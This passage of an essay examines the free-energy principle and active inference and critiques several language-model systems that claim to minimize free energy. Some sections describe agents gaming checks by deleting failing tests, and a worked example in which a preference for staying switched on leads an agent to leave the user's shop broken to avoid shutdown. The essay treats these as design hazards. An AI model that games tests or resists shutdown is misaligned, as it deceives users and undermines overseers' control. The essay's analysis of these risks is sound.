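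The last step, from this circle to inference, requires very little, as a stone lying in the sun shows. The air warms the stone's surface, and the surface warms its core. Each surface temperature corresponds to an average air temperature and an average core temperature, so a modeller can estimate the air temperature from the core temperature. When the air cools, the core cools too, and the estimate falls. *On Bayesian mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) calls such a link between inside and outside a synchronization map, and uses it to treat a system's internal states as the parameters of a belief about what lies beyond its blanket. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) makes the general claim that to hold a steady state against disturbances, the inside must "in some sense" model the outside and perform variational inference on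 it, which the stone does in a very weak sense.

### Why 37 degrees

A healthy person's core temperature stays close to 37 degrees. Suppose one woman's readings follow a Gaussian distribution with a mean of 37 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A reading of 35 then has a surprisal 8 nats higher than a reading of 37, which makes it about 3,000 times less probable. In active inference, her generative model contains this distribution as a prior preference. She predicts 37 degrees, senses a lower temperature, and can remove the error by shivering or fetching a coat. Animals whose models predicted a fatal temperature left few descendants, so natural selection, rather than a designer, set this preference.

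Physiologists usually explain the same behaviour with a target value and a feedback loop, as for a thermostat. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes how active inference replaces the target value with a distribution over desired sensations and gives the organism a model of how its actions affect them. Variational free energy only measures mismatch, so the biological content has to come from homeostasis, the ability to keep quantities such as blood sugar within a preferred range. The preferred body temperature of 37°C, for example, comes from physiology. With a different distribution, the same mathematics describes a corpse in a freezer, which holds its temperature more steadily than any living body.

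Even an agent whose only goal is homeostasis may do better without free energy. In *Homeostasis Revisited and Reformulated Through Hidden Markov Model Control*, Moreno-Bote (2026) compares minimizing variational free energy with directly maximizing the probability of desired observations, and finds that the direct method is better at reaching them. Free energy is an upper bound on surprisal, and the gap between the two can differ from action to action. Suppose that shivering would leave the cold woman with a surprisal of 1.0 and a gap of 0.8, while fetching a coat would leave her with a surprisal of 1.4 and a gap of 0.1. Minimizing free energy would select the coat, because its total is 1.5 and shivering's is 1.8, although shivering is more likely to keep her at 37 degrees.

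### The dark room

If organisms minimize surprisal, we might expect them to find a dark, quiet room and stay there. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, presents it as a dilemma, because surprisal depends on a model. If the organism has no substantive model and merely records how often each sensation occurs, the dark room is ideal. If it may have any model, the problem disappears, but then almost any behaviour minimizes surprisal under some model, and the hypothesis is true by definition.

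Friston accepts that surprisal depends on a model and denies that this is a defect. A dark room has low entropy because the same thing happens every hour, but an organism's surprisal depends on how improbable those hours are under its own model. Suppose a person's model gives a probability of 0.01 to an hour with no light, food or company. Each such hour then has a surprisal of 4.61 nats. For a cave animal whose model gives the same hour a probability of 0.99, the surprisal is 0.01 nats. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* makes the same point with a bat. So a creature that lives in dark rooms can exist only if it can survive in them, and Friston says that "the tautology here is deliberate". He compares it to natural selection, in which the surviving animals are the fit ones.

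This reply tacitly assumes that the person's expectations don't adapt to the room. If they did, she would get used to it. Suppose she starts by giving a dark hour a probability of 0.01, held as firmly as if she had already seen a hundred hours, one of them dark. After a hundred more hours, all dark, the probability is about 0.5 and the surprisal has fallen to 0.7. If she stays longer, she will end up preferring the dark. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, avoid this by stipulating that preferences about outcomes are fixed and do not depend on sensory input. That is sensible, since an animal should not come to prefer starvation by starving. But it exempts the most important part of the model from Bayesian learning, and it makes a prior preference behave much like a fixed test suite.

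The second reply from Friston's collaborators is that organisms also seek information. A familiar dark room offers nothing to learn, so an agent that values learning will leave it. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, argue that minimizing expected free energy leads naturally to such curious actions. But the information term is an added assumption, as three of them had argued in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, so this reply defends active inference and not the free-energy principle by itself.

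Schwartenbeck and colleagues get exploration from a different formula, which scores a plan by how closely its likely outcomes match the desired ones. An agent with no favourite outcome therefore tries to visit them all equally often. For example, they say people like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars because the bars differ less in value. This explains why a person might leave the room for a change, but varied outcomes aren't necessarily informative. An agent that seeks variety could keep watching a television showing random noise.

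The simple form of the objection fails because nobody has to claim that organisms seek monotony, but Thornton's dilemma remains. Andy Clark, the philosopher in the conversation, thinks the framework reveals a real unity in life and mind, but he worries that it allows for too many possible creatures to explain why humans have their particular design. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as a group of related worries, including whether a theory that covers everything has empirical content. Widening the theory's scope makes it easier to find a reason for leaving the room, because evolution and the body can count as parts of the model, but it also makes it harder to say what mechanism does the minimizing.

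### What a failed test threatens

In the online shop, the agent's standard comes from the user, who wants lower-case discount codes, from whoever wrote the tests, and from the developer, whose training made the model inclined to follow instructions. If the tests never pass, the user is annoyed and the shop may lose money, but the model's weights don't change and the next session starts as usual. The agent has nothing like a body temperature that failure would disturb.

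The difference matters most when an agent can reduce its error without doing the work. A hungry animal that switched off its hunger would feel no error, but it would starve, so selection works against that shortcut. A coding agent that deletes a failing test also removes its error but suffers no harm. An empty test suite is the loop's equivalent of the dark room, because no error can occur in either. The agent therefore needs an outside reason not to delete tests, such as an instruction, a penalty in training or a rule against editing them.

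Developers discard models that perform badly on whatever the developers measure. This is a little like natural selection, but it doesn't test whether a model can keep itself going. A model can survive without that ability because someone else pays for and repairs the computers it runs on.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2026), in *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, makes a similar distinction. He grants that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, have purposes, but argues that people impose them from outside, whereas living things act for purposes of their own. In his view, this holds even when an AI system pursues a goal its makers did not intend. He thinks AI systems could acquire purposes of their own without being biological, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already.

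The free-energy principle provides no basis for Shea's distinction. Ramstead and colleagues say that their framework, for principled reasons, allows no firm conclusion about what separates living things from non-living ones. On their account, a person does what a stone does in a more complicated way. To tell whether an agent has purposes of its own, we need a further theory of what makes a purpose belong to the agent.

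### Preferences instead of rewards

Some researchers hope active inference will free AI developers from writing goals by hand. Wen (2025) argues in *The Missing Reward* that agents which learn from their own experience would still need people to design a reward for every new task, so the shortage of training data would become a shortage of reward designers. He proposes replacing these rewards with a built-in drive to minimize free energy.

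Wen's example is a robot told to complete an enzyme test efficiently. The mixture turns unexpectedly acidic. A robot rewarded for speed might pour in a strong base and splash the corrosive liquid. Engineers could add a penalty for spills, but they would have to foresee every hazard like this. In his version, the robot measures the acidity first because it is uncertain, then adds the base slowly because it prefers to avoid spills.

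The first half of this is an advantage over a reward for speed alone, although a reinforcement learner that plans under uncertainty would also take the measurement. The second half still depends on a designer. Wen puts "avoid spilling corrosive reagents" into the C matrix, the table in which an active inference agent stores its preferences, and somebody has to write that entry. A preference for intact glassware does not follow from free energy, and neither does a body temperature of 37 degrees. If nobody thinks of spills, they will be missing from the table just as they would be missing from the reward.

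Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) report in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that researchers have paid hardly any attention to how a designer should specify an agent's preferences. When researchers put active inference agents into environments built for reinforcement learning, they commonly treat the environment's reward as the observation the agent desires, so the reward still sets the goal, as it does in reinforcement learning.

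How designers specify goals also affects how well an agent performs and what it learns. In one experiment, four agents had to find their way through a simple grid. Each had either a hard goal or a soft one, and either had intermediate goals along the route or did not. Hard and soft goals differ in how strongly the agent prefers to reach them. The agents with intermediate goals performed best overall but learned less about how their actions moved them around the grid. Reward designers face much the same choice when they decide whether to reward partial progress.

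### Building in a need

A designer can also give an agent energy that can run out. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained small neural networks to forage on a grid of 49 squares with three resources and three threats. Consuming a resource restores the agent's energy, and touching a threat reduces it. The episode ends when the agent runs out of energy, consumes all the resources or reaches 40 steps. The agent gets only noisy hints about the nearest resource and threat, so it has to remember what it has seen.

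Hayes was looking for allostasis, or preparing for a need before it becomes urgent, whereas homeostasis in the narrow sense corrects a shortage after it occurs. The networks' early internal activity helped predict whether an episode would succeed safely, efficiently and completely. The best predictor ranked a successful episode above an unsuccessful one about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Low energy was still easy to detect in the networks after Hayes removed the variables that explicitly encoded energy. Disturbing the networks' memory or energy mechanisms changed their behaviour or made their success harder to predict.

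These agents have something like a need, and they organize their behaviour partly around it. But their energy is a number the designer chose, and Hayes describes it as an engineered constraint, not a model of metabolism. The agents also learned from ordinary rewards for consuming resources and penalties for touching threats. When the number reaches zero, the episode stops and the next one begins. Unlike a cell, the network doesn't have to rebuild itself from what it eats.

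It is doubtful that an engineer should go further. There is a good case for letting a warehouse robot monitor its battery, or a coding agent its disk space, since either might otherwise stop halfway through a job. That requires only a modest preference that serves the task, whereas a preference for continued existence can compete with the task.

Suppose the coding agent gives a probability of 0.99 to seeing its tests pass, as before, and 0.999 to still being switched on. The user plans to shut it down when the job is done. If it finishes, the passing tests have a surprisal of 0.01 and the shutdown has a surprisal of 6.91, for a total of 6.92. If it leaves a test failing and stays on, the total is 4.61. When the agent has nothing to learn from either option, minimizing expected free energy favours leaving the shop broken. Two reasonable-looking preferences are enough to make the agent resist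 the user, without anyone adding a separate preference for doing so.

Agents may learn to preserve themselves even if nothing in their workings depends on it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* points out that language models learn to imitate text by people who have goals, and that people generally do not want to die. LawZero also reports that AI systems have resisted being shut down. A designer who made an agent's workings depend on self-maintenance would give this tendency a second source.

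*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring and limiting three properties: how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals. The fixed preferences that get an organism out of the dark room would count as rigid, and a self-maintaining agent would probably score high on all three. As Shea summarizes the policy choice, developers could build AI systems as increasingly powerful tools and leave living things as the only source of purposes. This seems better for a coding agent, since the user needs a working shop and gains nothing from an agent with a stake in its own survival.

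### A principle that also fits a stone

The free energy principle is too general to distinguish organisms from stones, and this generality is also the main complaint against it. In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes (2023) accepts that the cortex predicts its input and learns from its errors, but he objects to the principle as a theory of the whole brain. He writes that the principle is a tautology, as its supporters admit, and that anything that follows from it therefore also follows from the premise that an organism keeps itself intact.

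A tautology can still be valuable. Noether's theorem, which derives a conservation law from every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics, is mathematics that no experiment could refute, yet physicists use it constantly. Byrnes's test is whether people who avoid a result keep running into it while solving practical problems. Noether's theorem passes this test, but he says that every specific claim he has seen about the brain's algorithms was easier to discuss without free energy.

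His best example is a set of questions about a thermostat. What happens if its spring sticks a little, if two thermostats must both call for heat before the heater starts, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour? These questions are much easier to answer when the thermostat is treated as a feedback loop than when it is treated as a device predicting a constant temperature. Similarly, a programmer can work out, without using free-energy theory, what happens in a verification loop when a test is flaky, when two test suites must both pass, or when the agent may run the tests only once an hour.

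Ramstead and colleagues, who include Friston, agree that the principle has no empirical content of its own. They distinguish a principle, which is a piece of mathematics, from a mechanical theory, which uses the principle to derive equations of motion for a class of systems, and an empirical theory, which ties the terms in those equations to measurements. Experiments can refute only an empirical theory. Predictive coding and active inference become empirical theories once a researcher says which neurons or actions correspond to the parts of the model. Ramstead and colleagues consider it a virtue that the principle also covers stones, because they argue that a law that applied only to living or thinking things would bring back the old idea of a special life force.

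That answers the charge that the principle is bad science, because nobody faults calculus for being unfalsifiable. The principle could still be unhelpful if it doesn't lead researchers to good models they would otherwise have missed. The comparison with calculus also doesn't justify sentences such as "in order to minimize free energy, the agent learns an internal model", a common mistake that Byrnes objects to. An organism in a perfectly uniform environment could survive without learning anything, and the principle would still apply to it. A claim that might be false of some persisting system needs support beyond the principle.

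### Boundaries in the world and in the model

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in 1988 for networks of variables. A variable's blanket consists of the variables that directly influence it, the variables it directly influences, and the other direct influences on those. A statistician who knows the values of the variables in the blanket can ignore the rest of the network when predicting that variable. The blanket is part of her model and depends on how she draws the network.

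Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues (2018) later made a stronger claim in *The Markov blankets of life*, concluding that every living system has a Markov blanket. *Multiscale integration* identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane, which the cell must maintain to avoid dissolving into its surroundings. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2022) distinguish the statistician's tool, which they call a Pearl blanket, from the supposed physical boundary, which they call a Friston blanket. In 2021, co-author Manuel Baltieri summarized their argument that conclusions about what exists require metaphysical premises that the mathematics does not provide.

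Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction between the two readings of Markov blankets but think it too sharp, and propose a continuum instead. Ramstead and colleagues respond to the related criticism that the theory confuses a map with its territory. They argue that a scientist is mapping something that itself behaves as if it were a map. This leaves room for both kinds of model, but by saying "as if" they concede a good deal to the critics.

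For an AI agent, the choice of boundary has practical consequences. If a modeller draws the blanket around the language model alone, every test result comes from outside, but if the blanket also includes the software that runs the tests, the same result is an internal event. *From cognitivism to autopoiesis* describes an organism's boundaries as relative and variable, with blankets inside blankets. An agent's boundaries are at least as flexible, and the mathematics does not determine whether the test suite is part of the agent. If the agent can rewrite the tests, a designer has good reason to stop treating them as independent evidence, wherever the blanket is drawn.

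Memory causes another difficulty. Suppose the agent saved a file an hour ago and still has a copy of the text in its context. The file outside matches the copy inside, but nothing in the agent's current input or output accounts for the match, so inside and outside are not independent given the current state of the interface. A modeller can fix this by treating the whole record of inputs and outputs as the blanket, and Ramstead and colleagues review versions of the theory that deal with whole paths instead of momentary states. But the modeller has to choose the blanket, and different choices give different descriptions of the same program.

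### What the label leaves open

The free-energy principle applies to a verification loop about as well as it applies to a stone, because the loop stays within a limited set of states while it runs and a modeller can draw a boundary around it. Calling an agent "based on the free-energy principle" therefore rules out almost nothing. It doesn't imply that the agent makes forecasts, revises a belief in proportion to the evidence or ever looks for information.

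Ramstead and colleagues go further and say that an observer outside the blanket cannot meaningfully distinguish a system that performs inference from one that only appears to. But engineers can look inside their own software. They can read its code, probe its activations and change a stored belief to see whether the agent's actions change with it.

The phrase can still be useful if a designer who uses it can name the hidden states in the generative model, the form of the belief, the quantity that the program actually minimizes and the source of the preferences. Those details make the design a specific model that can succeed or fail. The source of the preferences deserves the closest attention, because an agent that prefers correct prices in the shop and an agent that prefers to stay switched on would fit the principle equally well.

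## Agents that claim to minimize free energy

Several designers of language-model systems claim that their systems minimize free energy, and some publish derivations to support this. A derivation links a formula to the theory, but the program may calculate something simpler. A reader can test how much the theory contributes by replacing "free energy" in the description with a plain name for what the program calculates. If the algorithm stays the same, the theory may have inspired the design, but it doesn't determine how the system works.

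### A supervisor for a therapist

In *An active inference strategy for prompting reliable responses…* (2025), Shusterman and colleagues describe a system for advising people with insomnia. One language model plays a therapist and drafts a reply using validated medical information. A second plays a supervisor and evaluates and adjusts the draft. Expert therapists, who didn't know who had written each reply, often rated the system's replies above those of human therapists.

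This is a verification loop with a second model as the verifier. It doesn't require a generative model, a belief or a free energy, and calling it editing would not change how it runs. The ratings are encouraging for the system as a whole, but they are not evidence for or against active inference.

### ODAR: confidence with a penalty for unevenness

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ODAR*, go further and start from an equation for free energy. Their system decides how much computation to spend on a question and which answer to return. GPT-5.1 answers easy questions alone. For harder ones, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checks its answer, and for the hardest, Claude writes five more answers and ODAR picks one of the six. The hidden state s is the reasoning path behind an answer, and the free energy of an answer y to a question x is

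F(y|x) = KL(q(s|y) || p(s|x)) − E_q[ln p(y|s,x)]

This is complexity minus accuracy, as in the patch example, but with the model's own answer in place of an observation. ODAR lowers F by choosing that answer rather than by improving a belief about an observation. If the belief were exact, F would equal the answer's surprisal, and ODAR would return the answer with the highest probability under the model.

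Ma and colleagues consider this formula intractable and replace it with

score(y) = mean(−ln p_t) + λ × variance(−ln p_t)

where p_t is the probability the model gave to token t, and λ is 0.1. (In practice, they average the first term over characters and then rescale each model's scores so that GPT-5.1 and Claude are comparable.) The program has no representation of s and no belief about it. A plain name for the score would be "average surprisal plus a penalty for uneven surprisal".

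The penalty comes from another theory, risk-sensitive control, in which an agent avoids variable losses as well as high ones. If L is the surprisal of a whole answer, a standard measure of risk is approximately

E[L] + (γ/2) × Var(L)

where γ sets how strongly the agent avoids risk. Both terms cover all the answers the model might give to the question, so they can't rank one answer above another. To score a single answer, Ma and colleagues assume that the variance among its tokens approximates the variance among all possible answers. But if that were exactly true, all of a model's answers to the same question would have the same variance, and the penalty would never affect the choice between them. The penalty can only be useful where the assumption fails.

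They also assume that differences between reasoning paths cause much more variance than differences in wording, so that high variance signals doubtful reasoning. This may be true across many answers, but a single answer follows only one path, so by their own reasoning the variance among its tokens comes from wording. Token probabilities may therefore vary more in a correct answer that contains an unusual name than in a fluent mistake.

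In the paper's worked example, the penalty adds at most 0.012 to any of the six scores, and the ranking is the same without it. A comparison on three benchmarks comes closest to isolating the score:

| Way of choosing the answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Highest confidence | 87.6% |
| Majority vote | 88.6% |
| Average log probability | 89.2% |
| ODAR's score | 90.4% |

The gain of 1.2 points over average log probability may not come from the variance penalty. Ma and colleagues attribute a 1.5% gain over unscaled voting to rescaling between models, and they don't say whether the other methods in the table also used rescaling. To isolate the penalty's effect, they would need to compare the rescaled score with and without it.

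ODAR also replaces expected free energy when deciding how much computation to use. A small regression predicts a question's difficulty from 24 features, such as its length and whether it contains mathematical symbols. The training target gives equal weight to the relative time people need for the question and GPT-5.1's failure rate. Human solving time is used as a proxy for epistemic value, but it is a weak one, because a long calculation can take people an hour without leaving much uncertainty about how to do it. The paper's formula for expected free energy also adds the information term instead of subtracting it, so minimizing expected free energy under this formula would steer the system away from information. This doesn't affect ODAR, which never evaluates the formula.

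The difficulty predictor seems useful. Assigning easy and hard routes at random, in the same proportions, lowered accuracy by 8.3 points. This result supports predicting difficulty, which can be done without free energy. There are also reasons to be cautious about the paper's results. The paper reports that ODAR averages 89.6% on the 23 benchmarks, but its scores average 84.0%. The strongest rival's reported average is 83.6%, but its scores average 78.7%. The paper also dates the versions of GPT-5.1 and Claude it used to January 2025, months before either model came out.

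In their review of related work, Ma and colleagues call their objective "free-energy-inspired" and its variance term a proxy, and say that it offers no full biological or probabilistic guarantee. That description is fair, but it is hard to reconcile with their appendix, where they call the derivation rigorous and deny that the variance term is a heuristic addition.

### FREIA: rewards for agreement and for surprise

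*Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the theory to train a model on questions without known answers. Its method, FREIA, samples eight answers to each question and treats each distinct answer as a hypothesis about the truth. An answer's weight is its share of the sample, squared and rescaled so that the weights add up to one. These weights serve as the belief, so FREIA, unlike ODAR, has a probability distribution. But that distribution comes from counting the model's own answers, without an observation model or any outside evidence.

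The reward for an answer is

R = C × (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0) + (1 − C) × tanh(−ln w)

The tanh function keeps the second part below 1. C measures agreement, from 0 when the distinct answers are equally common to 1 when all eight answers are the same. The reward therefore favours the majority answer when the answers mostly agree, and rare answers when they don't.

Huang and colleagues derive this reward from expected free energy under two assumptions, one of which is that the majority answer can stand in for the goal. This is reasonable for questions the model usually gets right, but on others it rewards a mistake that most of the answers share. It also changes the mathematics, because a prior preference that put all its probability on the majority answer would give every other answer an infinite penalty, whereas FREIA gives the others zero for this part of the reward.

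The other assumption is that an answer's surprisal can stand in for its epistemic value. This is much less plausible because of the noisy TV problem. If a model gives a strange answer one time in eight, that answer is surprising but adds no evidence about which answer is right.

C serves as the precision, but it measures only how much the answers agree, not how reliable they are. Expected free energy also doesn't normally lower the weight on information as it raises the weight on preferences. The paper calls the match between the reward and its weighted objective a theorem, but the proof only substitutes the assumed quantities for the original ones.

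The table applies the formula to questions on which the eight answers split into two groups.

| Split | C | Reward for majority answer | Reward for minority answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 3 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.72 |
| 6 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 7 to 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

Huang and colleagues use the 5 to 3 split to show how FREIA can preserve correct minority answers when the majority is wrong. But the formula only uses how common each answer is, not whether it is correct, so the three answers would get the same reward of 0.72 if they were wrong and the five were right. FREIA may still help by keeping the model from settling on one answer too early.

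The ablations are better designed than ODAR's. Huang and colleagues isolated the effect of adaptive weighting by replacing C with a fixed weight for a small maths model and measuring average accuracy on six benchmarks. Fixed weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the majority answer gave 36.1%, 37.1% and 37.8%, while the adaptive weight gave 38.5%. However, an existing method that rewards only the majority answer reached 38.1%, 0.4 points below the adaptive weight.

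With two other models, FREIA gained 0.6 and 0.5 points over voting. Most of the 0.5 came from a benchmark of 40 problems, where it solved one more problem than voting did. The rule may well be a small improvement, but an engineer could have written the same code by deciding to trust a vote less when it is close.

### PUMA: a belief about the client

*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) specifies much more of the theory in its user-state model. Its system, PUMA, counsels people who may want to change a habit such as smoking. The hidden state is the client's stage of readiness: seeing no problem, seeing one but having no plan, or preparing to act. The observation is what the client says. An action is one of 17 kinds of counselling behaviour, such as asking an open question or giving information. As the paper describes it, the generative model includes both how actions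 change the client's stage and how each stage affects what the client says.

Luo and colleagues derive variational free energy in the standard way, but their derivation of expected free energy takes one doubtful shortcut. The information gained from a reply is the uncertainty about the client's next stage before the reply, minus the expected uncertainty after it. They drop the first term because, they say, it hardly differs between actions. But the transition model is meant to predict how different actions affect the client, so some actions should leave the next stage more uncertain than others.

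Suppose PUMA assigns probability 1 to the stage in which a client sees a problem but has no plan. A bland remark will certainly leave the client at that stage. A question about next steps has an even chance of moving the client to the preparation stage, and the reply will identify the resulting stage with 90% accuracy.

| Action | Uncertainty before reply | Uncertainty after reply | Information gained |
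|---|---|---|---|
| Bland remark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Question about next steps | 0.69 nats | 0.33 nats | 0.37 nats |

The entries are rounded. If the agent has no preference between the outcomes, the full formula ranks the question above the remark. The shortened formula ranks the remark higher because the remark leaves less uncertainty.

The published prompts don't calculate either version. To choose an action, PUMA gives a language model the client's current stage, some notes on the client and a list of actions. The prompt contains two questions, what the counsellor still needs to learn and which action would best help the client change, along with an instruction to avoid repetition. The model returns the name of one action. A table of settings lists weights of 0.4 for information and 0.6 for preferences, but this prompt has no field for them.

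PUMA's belief update isn't Bayesian either. It combines its reading of the client's latest words with its earlier forecast of the client's stage by a weighted average:

new belief = 0.65 × reading + 0.35 × forecast

If the reading and the forecast both give preparation a probability of 0.8, their average is also 0.8. Bayes' rule would raise the probability to at least 0.94 if the two were independent pieces of evidence and the stages had started out equally likely. PUMA has a rough form of precision, because its readings of short replies are less confident. The setting that controls this confidence rises in steps from 0.50 for replies of fewer than six words to 0.85 for those of 25 words or more. The designers chose these values by hand, and the forecast always has the same weight.

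PUMA is the only one of these systems whose instructions include the theory's vocabulary. One prompt gives the language model the main objective of minimizing variational free energy. Removing that phrase might change the program's output, but Luo and colleagues don't report trying this.

Luo and colleagues tested PUMA on simulated clients. With the Qwen3-8B model, clients advanced by an average of 1.62 stages out of a possible two, compared with 1.07 for the best rival counsellor. Removing the step they call expected-free-energy action selection lowered the average to 1.41 and the share of clients who reached the preparation stage from 75.9% to 62.1%. If there were 29 clients, that would be a drop from 22 to 18.

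That ablation removes the whole action-selection prompt, including the instruction to avoid repetition. The rival counsellors often got stuck asking the same question, and the simulator gives a counsellor less and less credit for returning to the same topic. The instruction to avoid repetition could therefore explain much of the gain. A better control would keep the prompt and remove only the question about what the counsellor still needs to learn.

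Tests on transcripts of real counselling sessions give better evidence for keeping a separate record of the client's state. PUMA identified the client's current attitude to change in 63.9% of turns and predicted the next one in 53.2%. The best model that only read the conversation so far was larger but scored 60.2% and 43.0%. The theory's distinction between a current state and a forecast seems to have produced a useful design for this part of the system, even though the program doesn't compute a free energy.

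### Prakki's prompt chooser

Of these systems, only Prakki (2024), in *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems*, calculates expected free energy from an explicit model. The active inference agent sits above a research assistant built from language models and chooses the assistant's prompts and search terms. It has three hidden state factors:

- the combination of prompts in use, with 33 possible values;
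- the search term, with 11 possible values;
- the amount of information found, which can be none, basic or detailed.

The agent receives seven types of observation. Six are ratings by GPT-4o-mini, which scores the assistant's answers for accuracy, relevance and comprehensiveness, and the search results for relevance, usefulness and source quality. The seventh is the amount of information found. Probability tables link each hidden state to the observations it produces. The agent multiplies prior by likelihood to update its belief about each hidden-state factor, then scores possible actions two steps ahead. The score includes how much each action would reveal about the hidden states and the tables themselves.

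The theory determines what this program calculates, because without the information terms the agent would have a different objective and could make different choices. But some of the theoretical language has no counterpart in the code. For example, Prakki writes that updating a belief has thermodynamic costs, but the algorithm has no term for them.

An agent can follow the equations of active inference and still learn far too fast. In this agent, each of the 11 possible scores for a prompt starts with a count of 1, so the agent considers them all equally likely. A learning rate of 50 means that every observation adds 50 to a count. If a prompt scores 8 once, and the agent is sure which prompt it used, the probability it gives to another 8 jumps from 1/11 to 51/61, or 0.84. One grade from another language model hardly justifies that much confidence. Adding 1 instead of 50 would have raised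 the probability to only 2/12, or 0.17.

Two of the three hidden factors aren't hidden in the usual sense either, because the agent chooses the prompt and the search term itself. It has to learn how well each one works. This resembles the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler has to find out which slot machine pays best while playing them. Established methods for that problem already balance trying new options against using good ones, so they would be the natural comparison.

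For roughly its first 40 steps, Prakki's agent mostly ran searches, and later it mostly tested prompts. Its tables also developed clear patterns over the run. Prakki interprets this as a shift from exploration to exploitation as the agent found more information. But the model's table for the amount of information has only one possible action, so the agent expects the same progress in gathering information whatever it does. The prompt scores don't depend on the amount of information either. The model therefore gives the agent no reason to switch to prompts once it has found detailed information. The agent may simply have switched because it had fewer search terms than prompts to learn about.

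The paper also has no ablation and doesn't measure whether the assistant's answers improved. It therefore gives the least evidence that the theory helps, although it uses the theory most completely. The question-asking benchmark by Dutta and colleagues at least had a perfect player for comparison.

### The mathematics without the name

Some widely used methods minimize a variational free energy without advertising it. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) examined this in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The training objective to maximize is

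J(θ) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π_θ || π₀)

Here, π₀ is the original model, π_θ is the model in training, r(y) is the reward for an output y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average is over outputs from the model in training. Korbak and his co-authors show that the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. Dividing the objective by β and reversing its sign gives

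−J(θ)/β = KL(π_θ || π₀) − E[r(y)/β] = KL(π_θ || π*) − ln Z

The middle expression is complexity minus accuracy, and the last is the distance from the posterior plus a term that corresponds to surprisal. Maximizing the objective is therefore equivalent to minimizing a variational free energy.

Suppose a coding model's patches pass the tests 30% of the time. The reward is 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure, and β is 0.5. The likelihood is then 1 for a pass and e⁻², or 0.135, for a failure.

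| Trained model's pass rate | Complexity | Inaccuracy | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| 76% (the posterior) | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0 | 1.20 |

These figures assume that training changes only how often the model passes, not how likely each passing patch is relative to the others. With this penalty, the ideal model still fails about a quarter of the time, and a lower β would raise the pass rate. Without the penalty, a model could earn the maximum reward by writing the same passing patch every time, which Korbak and his co-authors call distribution collapse. In the Bayesian view, the penalty prevents this because the posterior keeps the prior's variety among patches that earn the same reward.

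Buckley co-wrote both the mathematical review of the free-energy principle and the critique of expected free energy, and Korbak co-wrote a commentary on Markov blankets, but their result doesn't depend on the principle. It also describes a different kind of inference from perception, in which the model infers what to write given that the output should be good. This doesn't give the trained agent a belief about why a test failed, and the objective doesn't reward looking for information.

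FREIA's training includes a small KL penalty of this kind. The equivalence is only approximate because FREIA rescales the rewards, but this ordinary penalty is still closer to variational free energy than the reward that FREIA names after free energy.

Particle-based sampling is another form of Bayesian inference, used while the model is answering. *Rollout Roulette* (Puri et al., 2025) applies it to maths problems. The model starts several solutions, called particles, and writes one step of each. A second model scores the partial solutions. The method then randomly draws a new set from them, with higher-scoring solutions more likely to be drawn, and extends those.

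In a simple version, four partial solutions with scores of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 would have on average 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 copies in the next set of four. A search that always kept the top two would drop the others permanently, even if a low score was a mistake. Random copying usually favours the highest-scoring solutions but sometimes keeps lower-scoring ones. With enough partial solutions, or particles, the sample approaches the posterior implied by the model and the scores. Puri and colleagues report that their method used extra computation 4 to 16 times as efficiently as comparable deterministic searches.

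This method approximates the posterior by sampling instead of by minimizing free energy. The particles represent a belief about which solution is right, and they change in proportion to the scores. Most of the systems named after free energy don't maintain and update a belief in this way. The method still depends on the scoring model, and if that model gives a common mistake high scores, more particles will converge on the mistake.

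### In defence of loose analogies

A designer can fairly reply that a useful idea doesn't need a strict derivation. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi introduced simulated annealing, a method based on the slow cooling of metals, to solve problems such as laying out computer chips. It accepts many changes that make the solution worse at first, and fewer as a "temperature" setting falls. Engineers use the method even though this setting doesn't represent the chip's physical temperature.

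The systems named after free energy also use some sensible ideas. ODAR uses less computation on easy questions, FREIA gives less weight to a close vote than to a clear one, and PUMA separates a client's present state from a forecast of the next. A designer can use a theory with several distinct parts as a checklist, asking what the agent doesn't know, what it expects to observe and what an action would reveal. A designer who thinks only of tests and repairs might not ask these questions.

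Comparisons with simpler designs are needed to show that an idea works, even when an analogy inspired it. Simulated annealing was inspired by metallurgy, but people use it because it solves problems. Huang and colleagues credit free-energy minimization with producing more adaptive reasoning than training on known answers. FREIA's average accuracy was 0.2 points higher than with that kind of training for one model, equal for another and 0.6 points higher for the third. A claim about free energy needs much stronger evidence than differences this small, particularly when the reward doesn't measure free energy.

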